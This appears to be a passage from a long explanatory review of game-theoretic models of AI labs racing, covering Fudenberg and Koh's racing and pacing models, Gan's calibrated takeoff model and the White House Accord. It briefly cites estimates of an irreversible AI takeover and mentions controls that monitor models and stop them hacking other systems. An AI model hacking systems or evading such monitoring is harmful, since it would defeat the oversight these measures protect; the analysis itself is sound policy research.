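Neither study varied the length of the race, so neither tested Han and colleagues' main prediction. A direct test would lower the chance that the race ends after each round from 20 to 2 percent. The race would last 54 rounds on average, and the prize would be worth less than 2 per round instead of 11. If the theory is right, people should play unsafe less often, especially when they meet a rival who starts safe.

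Both studies gave the final 100 units to whoever was ahead, even by half a step, so we can't tell how much of the unsafe play came from the winner-take-all prize. Measuring that would require a comparison group in which the two participants split the 100 units in proportion to their final progress.

The payoffs suggest that the way the prize is divided could make a big difference. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays safe, with a maximum setback risk of 60 percent, a participant who also always plays safe gets 59 units. If the leader takes everything, replacing one safe move with an unsafe one raises the expected payoff to 103. If the participants share the 100 units, the unsafe move raises progress from 9 steps to 9.5 and the participant's share from 50 percent to just over 51, but the risk of a setback lowers the expected payoff to about 58.

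Without an additional control group, that comparison would change both the payoff rule and who faces the risk. In the existing experiment, only the winner can suffer a setback, which makes a narrow defeat attractive when the risk is high. A shared prize has no clear loser, so both participants would have to face the risk. The researchers would therefore also need a group in which the leader still takes the whole prize but both participants face the risk. Comparing that group with the sharing group would isolate the effect of the payoff rule, and comparing it with the original game would show how much of people's behaviour came from the loser's immunity.

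## Does a race need a finish line?

In Han and colleagues' game, a longer race gives companies more reason to protect their income, but the race still ends with a prize. The older patent-race models also end with a prize. In Harris and Vickers's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), two players compete for an indivisible prize that goes to the first to reach the finishing line, and the winner often behaves exactly as if it had no rival. Their *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) adds luck to the race. In that model, the leader tries harder than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap narrows.

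Other economists have modelled races without a finish line. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2000) has two firms in an industry innovate forever, with each firm's profit depending on how many steps it is ahead or behind. If their products are very different, a lead hardly matters. As the products become closer substitutes, the profit curve gets steeper, until the leader takes everything. Firms that are level have a strong motive to innovate, because each wants to escape a rival that keeps its profits low. *A Perpetual Race to Stay Ahead* (Hörner, 2004) finds that competition isn't always fiercest when firms are close. A firm may also invest when it is well ahead, to make its lead last, or when it is behind, to stop its rival from getting out of reach. *Understanding Perpetual R&D Races* (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo) reports an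 experiment in which people played such a race. They invested most when they were close, and in most versions of the game one player ended up with an entrenched lead. None of these models includes a disaster, but Fudenberg and Koh add one in two papers from 2026.

### Stopping for good

In *Racing to Ruin*, two firms advance until each decides to stop for good, and neither can ever win. Each firm's income rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The danger comes from raising the frontier, the technology level of the more advanced firm. Once both firms have stopped, the hazard is zero, and they keep earning from the technology they already have.

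Suppose the firms are level, and one considers going a little further while its rival stays put. It earns 100 a year, which is worth 1,000 in total at a discount rate of 10 percent. A small step that permanently raises its income by 0.8 percent is worth 8. If the step also brings a 0.2 percent chance of a disaster that wipes out the firm's value, the expected loss is 2, so the firm takes the step. The discount rate doesn't affect this choice, because the gain and the loss are both proportional to the firm's total value. The firm keeps advancing as long as the proportional gain from each step exceeds the chance of disaster.

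Fudenberg and Koh apply this rule to a contest in which each firm's income is a prize multiplied by a share. The prize grows with the firm's own technology at a rate *b*, the standalone growth. The share follows the logistic formula with decisiveness *d*, which they write as γ. When the firms are level, a small step of size *x* raises a firm's share from one half by *x* × *d*/4, a proportional increase of *x* × *d*/2. The proportional gain from advancing is therefore *b* + *d*/2. If the hazard starts at *h* and grows at a rate *k*, it catches up with the gain when the frontier reaches

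ceiling = ln((*b* + *d*/2) / *h*) / *k*,

where ln is the natural logarithm. With a standalone growth of 0.3, an initial hazard of 0.2 and a hazard growth of 0.4, the formulas give these results:

| Decisiveness (*d*) | Proportional gain when level | Lowest possible frontier | Ceiling | Chance of disaster on the way to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 22% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 3.5 | 78% |
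| 2 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 4.7 | 94% |

This game has no winner, but a smoothly rising share of income is enough to raise the firms' chance of disaster from 22 percent to 94 percent.

The *d*/2 in the formula is the gain each firm expects from taking its rival's customers. Neither firm gets it while both are racing, because both advance and each keeps half the market. If the firms could agree on a common stopping point, they would count only the standalone growth and stop at 1.0, regardless of decisiveness. With decisiveness at 1 and a discount rate of 0.1, going to the ceiling leaves each firm about 30 percent worse off than that agreement would, and worse off than if neither had advanced at all.

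If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the frontier can't pass the ceiling. At the ceiling, a firm knows that if it stops, its rival will see this and stop too, because the rival no longer gains by continuing alone. Either firm can therefore end the race. The argument also works for more than two firms, since each one that stops can count on the rest to follow.

The frontier can also stop below the ceiling. If one firm stops early, its rival continues and takes a larger share of the market. The rival then has less to gain from going further, so it stops sooner than it would in a level race. At a decisiveness of 2, a firm that stops at 4.0 can expect its rival to stop at about 4.2 instead of 4.7. The early stopper keeps only 39 percent of the market, but the danger ends sooner. In the equilibrium where one firm has the role of stopping first, Fudenberg and Koh find that stopping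 early is worthwhile only when decisiveness is above about 1.8. Below that, both firms continue to the ceiling.

The lowest possible frontier is where a firm would stop if its rival never moved from its starting point. It is lower at a decisiveness of 2 than at 1 because a firm far ahead in a very decisive contest already has nearly the whole market.

The range isn't always so wide. In another of their examples, firms choose how much to produce and use technology to cut their costs. With one set of numbers, the frontier stops between 0.51 and 0.59. A bigger market makes these firms stop earlier, because their margins are already good and a further cost cut adds proportionally less to their profits.

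### Seeing a rival stop, and trusting it to

The ceiling holds only if each firm sees immediately when its rival stops and is sure that the rival will respond sensibly when it stops itself. Fudenberg and Koh drop these assumptions in an example where the hazard is so high that each firm would want to stop immediately if the other did too. If we read their units as years, a firm's own development raises its income at a rate of 50 percent a year, and its rival's development lowers it at a rate of 25 percent a year. The hazard is 1 a year, or a 63 percent chance of disaster within a year, and the discount rate is 10 percent a year.

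A firm that stops can't prove it right away. Its rival finds out after a random delay. With an average delay of two years, their formulas give these values for a firm, counted in years of its current income:

| What happens | Value |
|---|---|
| Both firms stop now | 10.0 |
| The rival stops now, and this firm races until it finds out | 5.5 |
| This firm stops now, and the rival races until it finds out | 3.2 |
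| Both race until disaster | 1.2 |
| This firm stops now, and the rival never does | 0.7 |

A firm whose rival is willing to stop too does better by stopping first, which is worth 3.2, than by racing, which is worth 1.2. This advantage shrinks as detection gets slower, and it disappears when the average delay reaches 15 years. With longer delays, it is an equilibrium for both firms to race until disaster, although there are also equilibria in which they stop.

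Fifteen years is a long time not to notice that a competitor has stopped, but the hazard in this example is enormous. The formula for the longest delay that rules out an endless race is

(hazard − own growth + loss to rival) / (discount rate × own growth).

With a hazard of 0.6 and a discount rate of 30 percent, the limit falls to 2.3 years. An endless race is easier to sustain when the danger is lower or the racers are less patient.

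Fast detection doesn't restore the ceiling completely, because each firm would rather stop second and so waits a little in the hope that the other will stop first. But the firm that stops second gains only the extra income it earns before it detects that the other has stopped. The wait is therefore short, and the upper limit on how far the frontier passes the ceiling, on average, shrinks roughly in proportion to the detection delay.

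Distrust does more damage than slow detection. If a firm thinks its rival may never stop, it has to weigh that risk before stopping first. With the numbers in the table, stopping first is worth 3.2 if the rival is willing to follow and 0.7 if it isn't, while racing is worth 1.2. Stopping first is better than racing only if the firm puts the chance of a willing rival above 17 percent. The threshold falls to 9 percent if the firms agree on a date to stop together, because a willing rival then stops at the same moment.

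If each firm puts the chance that the other is willing to stop below 9 percent, every equilibrium is a race until disaster, even if both are willing. Between 9 and 17 percent, an agreed stop and an endless race are both equilibria. Above 17 percent, two willing firms can still race forever, but this becomes less likely as trust grows. At 50 percent, the probability that they do is at most about 4 percent.

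These thresholds are low because racing is nearly suicidal in this example. With a hazard of 0.6 and a discount rate of 30 percent, they rise from 9 and 17 percent to 64 and 90 percent under the same formulas. A firm would then have to be almost certain that its rival would follow before it stopped first. Early in 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said they would prefer to slow down if their competitors did, which is also what a firm between the two thresholds would prefer.

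More transparency can make things worse at first. If two firms have agreed to stop on a certain date, one can cheat by racing until it sees that the other has really stopped. Faster detection makes cheating less risky, because the cheating firm spends less time in a dangerous race. In the first example, suppose a firm puts the chance that its rival is willing to stop at 8 percent. An agreed stop is possible while the average delay in detecting a stop is longer than about 2.3 years. With a shorter delay, the risk of racing on to check is so low that the agreement fails. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when the delay drops below about seven months. A small improvement in monitoring between rivals who hardly trust each other could therefore do harm, while a large one would help.

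### Slowing down together

Real developers can also slow down, pause, and start again. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can each choose any speed between zero and one at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed between zero and one. There is a hazard only while the frontier is above the threshold, and it may grow with the distance between them. If the firms pause, the hazard persists until the threshold catches up.

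Pacing means advancing capabilities no faster than safety work can keep up. In this model, firms that pace keep the frontier exactly on the threshold, while firms that race develop at full speed and push the frontier past it.

One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples is easier to follow if we read a unit of time as ten years. At full speed, a firm's own development raises its profit at a rate of 20 percent a year, and its rival's development lowers that profit at a rate of 10 percent a year. The discount rate is 30 percent a year, and the safety threshold moves at half of full speed.

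A firm that slows to half speed loses 10 points of profit growth a year. If its rival slows too, the firm gets 5 of these points back, so the net cost is 5 points. In return, it avoids the hazard. Whether this is a good bargain depends on how the hazard compares with these two costs:

| Hazard a year when racing | What firms do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Race. Permanent pacing isn't an equilibrium. |
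| 5% to 10% | Either race forever or pace, depending on what each expects of the other. |
| Above 10% | Pace. Racing whatever happens isn't an equilibrium. |

When the hazard grows with distance, Fudenberg and Koh replace it with an effective hazard, which is the constant hazard at which a race from the threshold would be worth the same to the firms.

A low hazard in this table is low compared with the firms' profits, but it may still alarm everyone else. At a hazard of 4 percent a year, two firms that race for ten years have a 33 percent chance of causing a disaster. Both firms prefer the race to pacing, so this isn't a failure to coordinate. They count only their own lost profits, and Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to support if firms also counted the harm to society.

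Between 5 and 10 percent, both firms would be better off pacing, but neither can bring this about just by slowing down. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the effective hazard is 9 percent. The leader is on the threshold, and the laggard is behind by the equivalent of one year's development at full speed. If the leader slows to the threshold's speed, the laggard catches up in two years. The leader's decision depends on what it thinks will happen then:

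| Leader's choice | Value in years of its current profit |
|---|---|
| Slow down, and both firms pace once they are level | 3.70 |
| Race | 3.45 |
| Slow down, and both firms race once they are level | 3.40 |

The leader should slow down if it expects the laggard to pace after catching up. If it expects the laggard to keep racing, slowing down yields only two safe years and the leader loses its lead.

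A leader also has to be willing to let its rival catch up. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant 9 percent, the formulas imply that the leader waits only if its lead is less than about three years of full-speed development. With a longer lead, it races forever. In Armstrong and colleagues' game, by contrast, a big lead lets the leader take every precaution because it has already won. Without a finish line, the leader earns income from its lead only while it stays ahead.

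Pacing also becomes impossible if safety work has fallen too far behind. Firms above the threshold must stop completely and wait, still facing the hazard while their profits don't grow. With the same numbers, two evenly matched firms will wait for up to about 15 months. If safety needs longer than that to catch up, they race instead, and the danger becomes permanent.

Developers give up less by pacing when safety research is faster. If the threshold moved at three quarters of full speed, the limits of 5 and 10 percent would drop to 2.5 and 5 percent, and a hazard of 9 percent would be more than enough to rule out the racing equilibrium. But if the hazard rises in proportion to the distance past the threshold, the racing equilibrium can survive even when safety research moves at close to full speed. The race then pulls away from the threshold so slowly that the hazard stays low for a long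 time.

The firms' threat to race helps make restraint possible. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the hazard never exceeds the upper limit (10 percent in the example), firms can sustain pacing exactly when they prefer it to a joint race. Each firm paces for as long as the other does, and any departure sets off a race that never ends. This threat works only if firms have time to carry it out. In the short races in the last section, they don't, because the rival takes the prize before anyone can respond.

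Firms that cooperate successfully don't necessarily choose safety, though. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the firms are patient enough and the hazard is between the two limits, there is an equilibrium in which both earn more than they would by pacing. The firms take turns developing beyond the threshold, and each accepts some risk during the other's turn in exchange for a turn of its own.

A race can therefore go on forever without a final prize, as long as a better position pays more. Without a finish line, firms can hold back, because each has income to lose and time to respond to the other. But they may still race, either because the hazard is small relative to the extra profit or because each expects the other to race.

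A more decisive contest widens the range in which firms can get stuck in a race that neither wants, but it doesn't stop them from pacing together if they trust each other. In the score contest from *Racing to Ruin*, a firm in a level race gains *b* + *d*/2 from its own step and loses *d*/2 from its rival's, where *b* is standalone growth and *d* is decisiveness. If we use these rates in the pacing model, the *d*/2 cancels when both firms slow down, so the net cost of slowing down together depends only on *b*. The cost of slowing down alone still includes *d*/2. The example above corresponds to a standalone growth of 10 percent a year and a decisiveness of 0.2. Doubling the decisiveness would leave the lower limit at 5 percent and raise the upper one from 10 to 15 percent. This comparison is rough because the two models match only when the firms are nearly level.

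### Models that rivals can't see

So far, each firm in the pacing model can always see the other's capability. But AI companies often have internal models that are ahead of the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it. Until a model is deployed, the rival can't see it, and it brings neither profit nor danger.

A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead until its rival finds out. In the example, a firm that races in secret for two years gains the equivalent of one year's development at full speed. The rival then starts to race too, but at the same speed, so it never closes the gap. The longer the rival takes to find out, the larger the lead and the more tempting it is to cheat.

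Here is the longest lag at which pacing survives, calculated from their formulas with a constant hazard above the threshold:

| Hazard a year | Longest lag that allows pacing |
|---|---|
| 5% | None |
| 6% | 11 months |
| 7% | 2.0 years |
| 8% | 3.5 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% or more | Any length |

At 10 percent, a firm has no reason to cheat even if nobody ever finds out, because the danger it would create outweighs the lead's value to the firm. Near the lower limit, even a few months of secrecy can be enough to break an agreement.

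Secrecy also does more harm when the contest is more decisive. If decisiveness doubles as before, the longest lag at a hazard of 9 percent drops from 6.1 years to 1.9 years, because a hidden lead is worth more.

Patent races show a similar effect. In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a 1983 paper by Fudenberg and three other economists, a follower drops out if the leader can guarantee that it will stay ahead until the race ends. Whether the leader can do that depends on what the firms know about each other. A firm that can't see its rival's progress may not respond in time, which gives the follower a reason to keep competing. In the pacing model, being unable to see a rival's progress instead gives a firm a reason to break an agreement.

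Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before they deploy a model. An outside organisation such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, could place evaluators inside a company to follow its internal research. This would shorten or remove the lag without requiring an earlier release.

The assumption that a hidden model is harmless until release is hard to accept for AI. The METR report that Fudenberg and Koh cite for the gap between public and internal models is an assessment of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. If internal models are dangerous, a firm that cheats exposes itself to the danger earlier, which should discourage cheating a little. But it also exposes its rival, which doesn't yet know there is anything to respond to.

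### Two equal firms and one known hazard

In *Racing to Ruin*, the danger ends when the firms stop. That fits an accident during development, but a powerful system that already exists may go on being dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh consider what happens if the hazard stays at its peak level after everybody has stopped. A firm then can't escape the existing danger by stopping, so it cares only about how much a further step would add. Each firm now stops when

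proportional gain ≤ (rate at which the hazard is rising) / (discount rate + hazard).

In the score contest, the hazard rises at 0.4 times its own level, so the right-hand side is always below 0.4. At a decisiveness of 1, the gain is 0.8, so the condition is never met and the ceiling of 3.5 disappears. Any decisiveness above 0.2 removes it. A higher hazard can even prolong the race, because firms that expect a disaster anyway have less to lose from making it slightly more likely. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* avoids the problem only because safety eventually catches up with firms that pause. If it never did, pausing would be pointless in that model too.

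Both models also assume that a firm keeps earning profits after it stops or slows down. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm earns a steady income once it and its rival have both stopped. An AI company that stopped improving its models could lose customers to newcomers and free copies even if its main rival kept its word. Its income would then shrink, and it would have less to protect by stopping. However, development costs nothing in either model, while frontier labs spend heavily on chips and staff. A lab that slowed down would save some of that money, which makes slowing down more attractive than the formulas suggest.

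The firms in both papers know the hazard and agree on it. In the pacing example, a hazard of 4 percent a year makes pacing impossible, and one of 6 percent makes it possible. Nobody can estimate the risk of an AI disaster that precisely. Real firms may also disagree about the hazard. A firm that believes it is 4 percent prefers to race even if its rival believes it is 12 percent, and because the danger depends only on the frontier, the cautious firm can't make the race safe by slowing down. The more optimistic firm effectively sets the risk for both, much as the most reckless player does in Polborn's model.

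The firms are also identical, apart from any lead one may have. In practice, one firm may have more computing power or better researchers and could keep pulling ahead. In the tug-of-war contests described earlier, a player who falls far behind gives up. According to *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, one condition for contestants to keep spending nearly the full value of the prize is that the lead can always change hands. In the pacing model, the laggard never gives up, because development is free and catching up always raises its profit. If catching up were expensive, a weak laggard might drop out. The leader would then lose its main reason to race, but it would also no longer face the rival's threat to race, which helps keep it in check.

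The conditions are harder to meet with more than two firms. Fudenberg and Koh's argument for the ceiling extends to any number of firms, but only if all of them see each other and are sure to respond. Suppose each of a firm's four rivals has a 90 percent chance of being willing to stop, independently of the others. The chance that all four are willing is only 66 percent, and the danger remains if even one firm at the frontier is unwilling.

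Neither paper lets firms choose how much to spend on safety. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the threshold advances at the same speed whatever firms do, so they can be careless only by going too fast. If they could also cut corners, as in the earlier games, a lab that moved researchers from safety to capabilities would widen the gap by both slowing the threshold and pushing the frontier forward. Firms that wanted to pace would then have to watch each other's safety budgets as well as their models.

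## How much of the danger comes from the contest in a calibrated takeoff?

Fudenberg and Koh's firms compete forever, whereas the three labs in Gan's model compete only until the end of the takeoff, when one wins a commercial prize. Gan asks how much faster the labs go than they would under a rule that bound them all, and how much of the extra speed comes from competing for the prize.

### Eighteen months at full speed

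At full speed, labs in the model put 50 percent of their compute into research that makes AI more capable, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers, and the takeoff lasts 18 months. Progress accelerates because compute doubles every six months and better models make research more productive. The labs need about 15 months to cover the first half of Gan's capability scale and 3 months to cover the second half.

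The danger has two parts. State hazard comes from the models that a lab is already running, and it builds up month by month. Step hazard comes from training stronger models, which may behave in ways that nobody expects, and it builds up with every gain in capability. Safety knowledge, S, reduces both:

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of progress) × exp(−S).

A year of safety research at the 5 percent share adds about 1.03 to S, which cuts the hazard at every later stage to 36 percent of what it would have been. A slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches each level of capability, but it also spends more months at that level. With Gan's main numbers, the extra knowledge matters more than the extra months.

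Four of those numbers come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for regulating AI companies. It describes three companies that would finish the takeoff in 18 months at full speed, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. If outside assessors estimated each company's risk and the government capped it, the chance would fall to about 40 percent. Gan sets the model's hazard to match these figures, with three quarters of the hazard in the second half of the capability scale.

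### When a lab will accept a month's delay

If there is no disaster, each lab keeps a stake of its own, and one lab also wins a prize worth three times that stake. Decisiveness, κ (kappa), is 0.075 per month, so each month of lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08. A lab a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning the prize, compared with 33 percent if all three are level.

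Suppose all three labs are racing at full speed, and one considers arriving a month later. Gan defines "the value of a month", V, as the cumulative hazard the industry would avoid if every lab took one more month. At full speed V is about 8.3 percent, which would raise the chance of avoiding a disaster from 25 to about 27 percent. But each lab causes only a third of the hazard, so one lab's delay avoids 2.75 percent.

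At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the delay lowers the lab's expected payoff by 0.25 percent. It also lowers the lab's chance of winning the prize by about 1.7 percentage points. Since the prize is worth three stakes, the lab loses another 0.05 of a stake. Its expected payoff if no disaster occurs is two stakes (its own, plus a one-in-three chance of three more), so this second loss is 2.5 percent. The two losses total 2.75 percent, exactly what the lab gains in safety, so it has no reason to change speed.

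For any number of labs N, with a monthly discount rate r, a lab accepts the delay only if

V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N,

where π is the prize's share of everything the labs could win. Here π is one half, because the three stakes together are worth as much as the prize. Multiplying by N gives

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle. With three labs it is 8.25 percent a month, of which 0.75 percentage points come from discounting and shared danger and 7.5 from the contest.

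A common rule would set the same research share for every lab, at the level that maximizes their combined payoff. If all the labs take an extra month, no lab's odds of winning change and the industry gets the full safety benefit. The delay is then worthwhile whenever V is at least r, or 0.25 percent. A racing lab needs 33 times as much extra safety before it will accept the same delay.

### The race and the common rule

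Gan's results for these cases, and for some variations on them, are:

| Case | Compute for capability research | Takeoff (months) | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| No contest (decisiveness of zero) | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Decisiveness halved | 8% | 29.4 | 49% |
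| Decisiveness doubled | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |
| Two racing labs | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

Doubling decisiveness does less than halving it because the labs run out of compute to add to capability research. Safety research always takes 5 percent, so capability research can't go above 95 percent. The size of the prize has the same effect as decisiveness because the hurdle depends on their product. If the prize is a quarter of what the labs could win instead of half, the chance of disaster falls to 49 percent, the same as when decisiveness is halved.

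Each added lab raises the hurdle, partly because there is one more rival to take the prize from and partly because each lab causes a smaller share of the total danger. This assumes that the danger at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs. If every new lab adds its own danger, the contest part of the hurdle peaks at three labs and then falls, but the total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculates, which go up to five labs.

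The common rule comes close to a pause. A share of 0.06 percent is about one chip in 1,700. The labs finish only because compute keeps doubling for nearly six years, to almost 3,000 times its original amount. Gan assumes this growth continues whatever the labs do. But chip purchases depend partly on the expectation of better models, so a rule this strict might also slow that growth.

### 91 percent or 39 percent

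Labs race in this model for two reasons. They want the prize, and they count only a third of the danger they cause. Gan removes each reason separately to see how much difference it makes:

| | Labs compete for the prize | No contest |
|---|---|---|
| Each lab counts a third of the danger it causes | 75% | 12% |
| Each lab counts all of the danger it causes | 33% | 6% |

The chance of disaster is 69 percentage points higher in the race than under the common rule. Removing the contest first lowers the chance from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of that gap. If the labs first start counting all the danger they cause, the chance drops from 75 to 33 percent. Removing the contest then lowers it to 6 percent, and this second step closes only 39 percent of the gap.

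The order matters because the two reasons multiply each other. Arriving a month sooner gains a lab 0.25 percent from discounting and 2.5 percent from the contest. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger weighs both gains three times as heavily against the hazard. Without the contest, only the 0.25 percent gain is left to triple. Neither order is more correct, and averaging the two attributes about 65 percent of the gap to the contest.

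These figures assume a very dangerous takeoff. When Gan recalculates them for a 25 percent chance of disaster at full speed, the contest accounts for 69 or 20 percent of the gap, with an average of 44 percent. The fitted decisiveness also falls, because V is only 1.7 percent a month at this level of danger and a much weaker contest is enough to make labs race at the same speed. By Gan's formula, decisiveness is about 0.01, and a year's lead multiplies a lab's odds by roughly 1.1 instead of 2.5. The same behaviour therefore fits a contest in which a lead matters a good deal if AI is very dangerous, or one that is nearly a lottery if it is less dangerous.

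### Shorter and longer takeoffs

Gan repeats the calculation for takeoffs of 9 to 36 months. He keeps decisiveness at 0.075 in one set of runs, and in another sets it to whatever value makes labs choose 50 percent research.

| Full-speed takeoff (months) | Decisiveness needed for 50% research | Research share with decisiveness at 0.075 | Chance of disaster in that race | Chance under a common rule |
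|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | None works | 95% | 77% | 10% |
| 12 | None works | 95% | 79% | 8% |
| 18 | 0.075 | 50% | 75% | 6% |
| 24 | 0.085 | 37% | 70% | 5% |
| 36 | 0.096 | 33% | 66% | 4% |

Labs race harder in a shorter takeoff because delay improves safety less, even though a month's lead is worth exactly the same. Arriving later lets a lab learn more but exposes it to its existing models for longer. In an 18-month takeoff at 50 percent research, the benefit from learning is 10.8 percent a month and the harm from exposure is 2.6 percent. In a 9-month takeoff, the benefit is about the same, but the harm is 6.4 percent because the same total danger is spread over half the time.

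This is also why no takeoff shorter than about 13 months fits the assumed speed. A lab settles at 50 percent only if going faster would add more danger than it is worth and going slower would reduce the danger too little. That requires V to rise as labs put more into research. In a 9-month takeoff, V peaks at 16 percent research and then falls. For a lab at 50 percent, each further increase in speed then adds less danger than the last, and each further cut removes more. The lab does better either by going as fast as it can or by almost stopping, so 50 percent is worse than the speeds near it, whatever the value of decisiveness.

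With decisiveness held at 0.075, labs in a 9-month takeoff put everything they can into capability research, so the failure to fit doesn't mean that short takeoffs are calm.

Two of Gan's assumptions probably make takeoff length look less important than it is. Gan assumes that full speed carries a 75 percent risk at every length, although a 36-month takeoff leaves four times as long for safety research as a 9-month one. Gan also assumes that decisiveness describes how customers reward a head start, and so need not depend on takeoff length. But a month's lead covers a ninth of a 9-month takeoff and only a thirty-sixth of a 36-month one. If a lead matters in proportion to the share of the takeoff it covers, decisiveness should be lower in long takeoffs, and labs in them would slow down more than the table shows. Short takeoffs would change less, because their labs are already at the 95 percent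 limit.

### Holding back alone

Suppose one of the three labs adopts the common rule's research share by itself, while its rivals choose whatever suits them:

| The restrained lab's research share | Its rivals' share | Chance of disaster | Chance if all three did the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

In the first row, the lab achieves 27 percent of what the common rule would. Most of that comes from removing its own third of the hazard, which would lower the chance of disaster to about 61 percent if the rivals did not react. The rest comes from the rivals slowing slightly. With one competitor practically out of the race, the two rivals each have nearly an even chance of the prize, so they have more to lose in a disaster and slightly less to gain from another month of lead. If the prize were worth less than three stakes,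 though, rivals would respond to a small act of restraint by speeding up.

By Gan's formulas, the restrained lab's chance of winning the prize falls from 33 percent to about 1 percent, and its expected payoff falls by about a fifth even though the world is safer. If all three labs followed the rule, each would expect more than three times the payoff it gets from racing.

A voluntary pledge by all three labs would not hold in this model, because any one of them would gain by speeding up again. This is partly because Gan has each lab pick one research share for the whole takeoff, so the others can't punish a lab that breaks its word. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, firms can punish a defector, and the threat of punishment keeps them to an agreement. Whether a pledge could work during a real takeoff depends on how quickly labs would notice cheating and how much of the takeoff would be left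 by then.

### Publishing everything

Gan finds one other way to reach the common rule's speed. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, they would all work from the same frontier and none could get ahead, which would remove the contest. Each lab would also weigh earlier arrival against the danger in the same proportion as the whole industry does, because its research would have a third of the effect of all three labs' research on both everyone's arrival time and the shared hazard. The average research share falls to 0.06 percent, compared with 0.33 percent when only the contest disappears.

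The result requires complete and immediate publication. If labs delay publishing, they keep a head start until they do, and any research they keep private gives them a reason to race again. The model also leaves out that published findings would reach foreign rivals. AI Futures Project recommends making all AI research public under an international agreement, but thinks it would be less desirable for the United States to do this alone.

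For a single country, AI Futures Project instead proposes that companies spend a minimum share of their compute, perhaps 25 percent, on safety research whose code and results they publish. Auditors would not have to decide whether a project was about safety, because a company that used this compute for capabilities would pay for the work alone and share the benefit with every competitor. This relies on the same incentive as Gan's result but applies it to only part of a lab's work, so labs could still race with the rest.

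### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. (OpenAI's president signed for it.) Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text, which commits each company to four layers of control:

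- internal controls that monitor models for dangerous abilities and stop them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed

The accord is voluntary and has no penalties, though the signatories accept that governments might eventually write the four layers into law. It doesn't create a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms in Axios as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

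Gan argues that the accord won't slow the race, because it has no terms on speed. Each lab still faces the 8.25 percent hurdle. Turning the four layers into law would make them binding, but the labs would still set their own speed.

The accord could still reduce the danger by making labs do more or better safety work. Gan estimates this effect by raising every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent. The chance of disaster falls from 75 to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent under a common rule with the same safety share. The labs use some of the added safety to go faster, raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent, which is all the compute they have left. They also speed up if safety research becomes 25 percent more productive, so the chance of disaster falls to 66 percent instead of the 63 percent it would reach if they kept to the same speed.

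These are not forecasts of what the accord will do, because Gan's labs have no auditors and the model doesn't represent a board that delays an AI model after a bad test. If audits led to such delays, they would affect speed as well as safety. The signatories have also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They could eventually discuss pace at these meetings, though Gan notes that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

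### How much depends on the calibration

Gan takes the racing speed as an input, assuming that labs put half of their compute into capability research, and then finds the decisiveness that would make them do so. Discounting and shared danger explain 0.75 of the 8.25 percent hurdle, and Gan attributes the rest to the contest. Any other motive for speed, such as pressure from investors or a belief that the danger is small, therefore counts as part of the contest. Gan acknowledges that the contest's share of the hurdle largely follows from the speed chosen at the start.

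The contest's share of the hurdle also depends on how patient the labs are. Gan's discount rate is 3 percent a year, while Fudenberg and Koh used 30 percent in their pacing example. At 30 percent, discounting and shared danger would account for 7.5 points of the 8.25 percent hurdle, and the contest for less than a tenth of it. The labs would also choose a much faster common rule, with nearly a one-third chance of disaster.

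If the chance of disaster at full speed is below about 12 percent, discounting and shared danger are enough to push labs past 50 percent research, even without the contest. Gan mentions surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10 percent. Those estimates are not specifically about a full-speed takeoff, but anyone who accepts them for that case should doubt that the model can explain the race.

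AI Futures Project gave its figures only "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about both takeoff speed and the difficulty of making AI safe. Its forecasting model gives median estimates of 9 to 18 months for this part of the takeoff, but the 90th percentiles run from 3.6 to 15.5 years, far beyond Gan's slowest case. The takeoff's start date is also very uncertain. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) notes that changing one of the forecasting model's 33 parameters could move the arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049.

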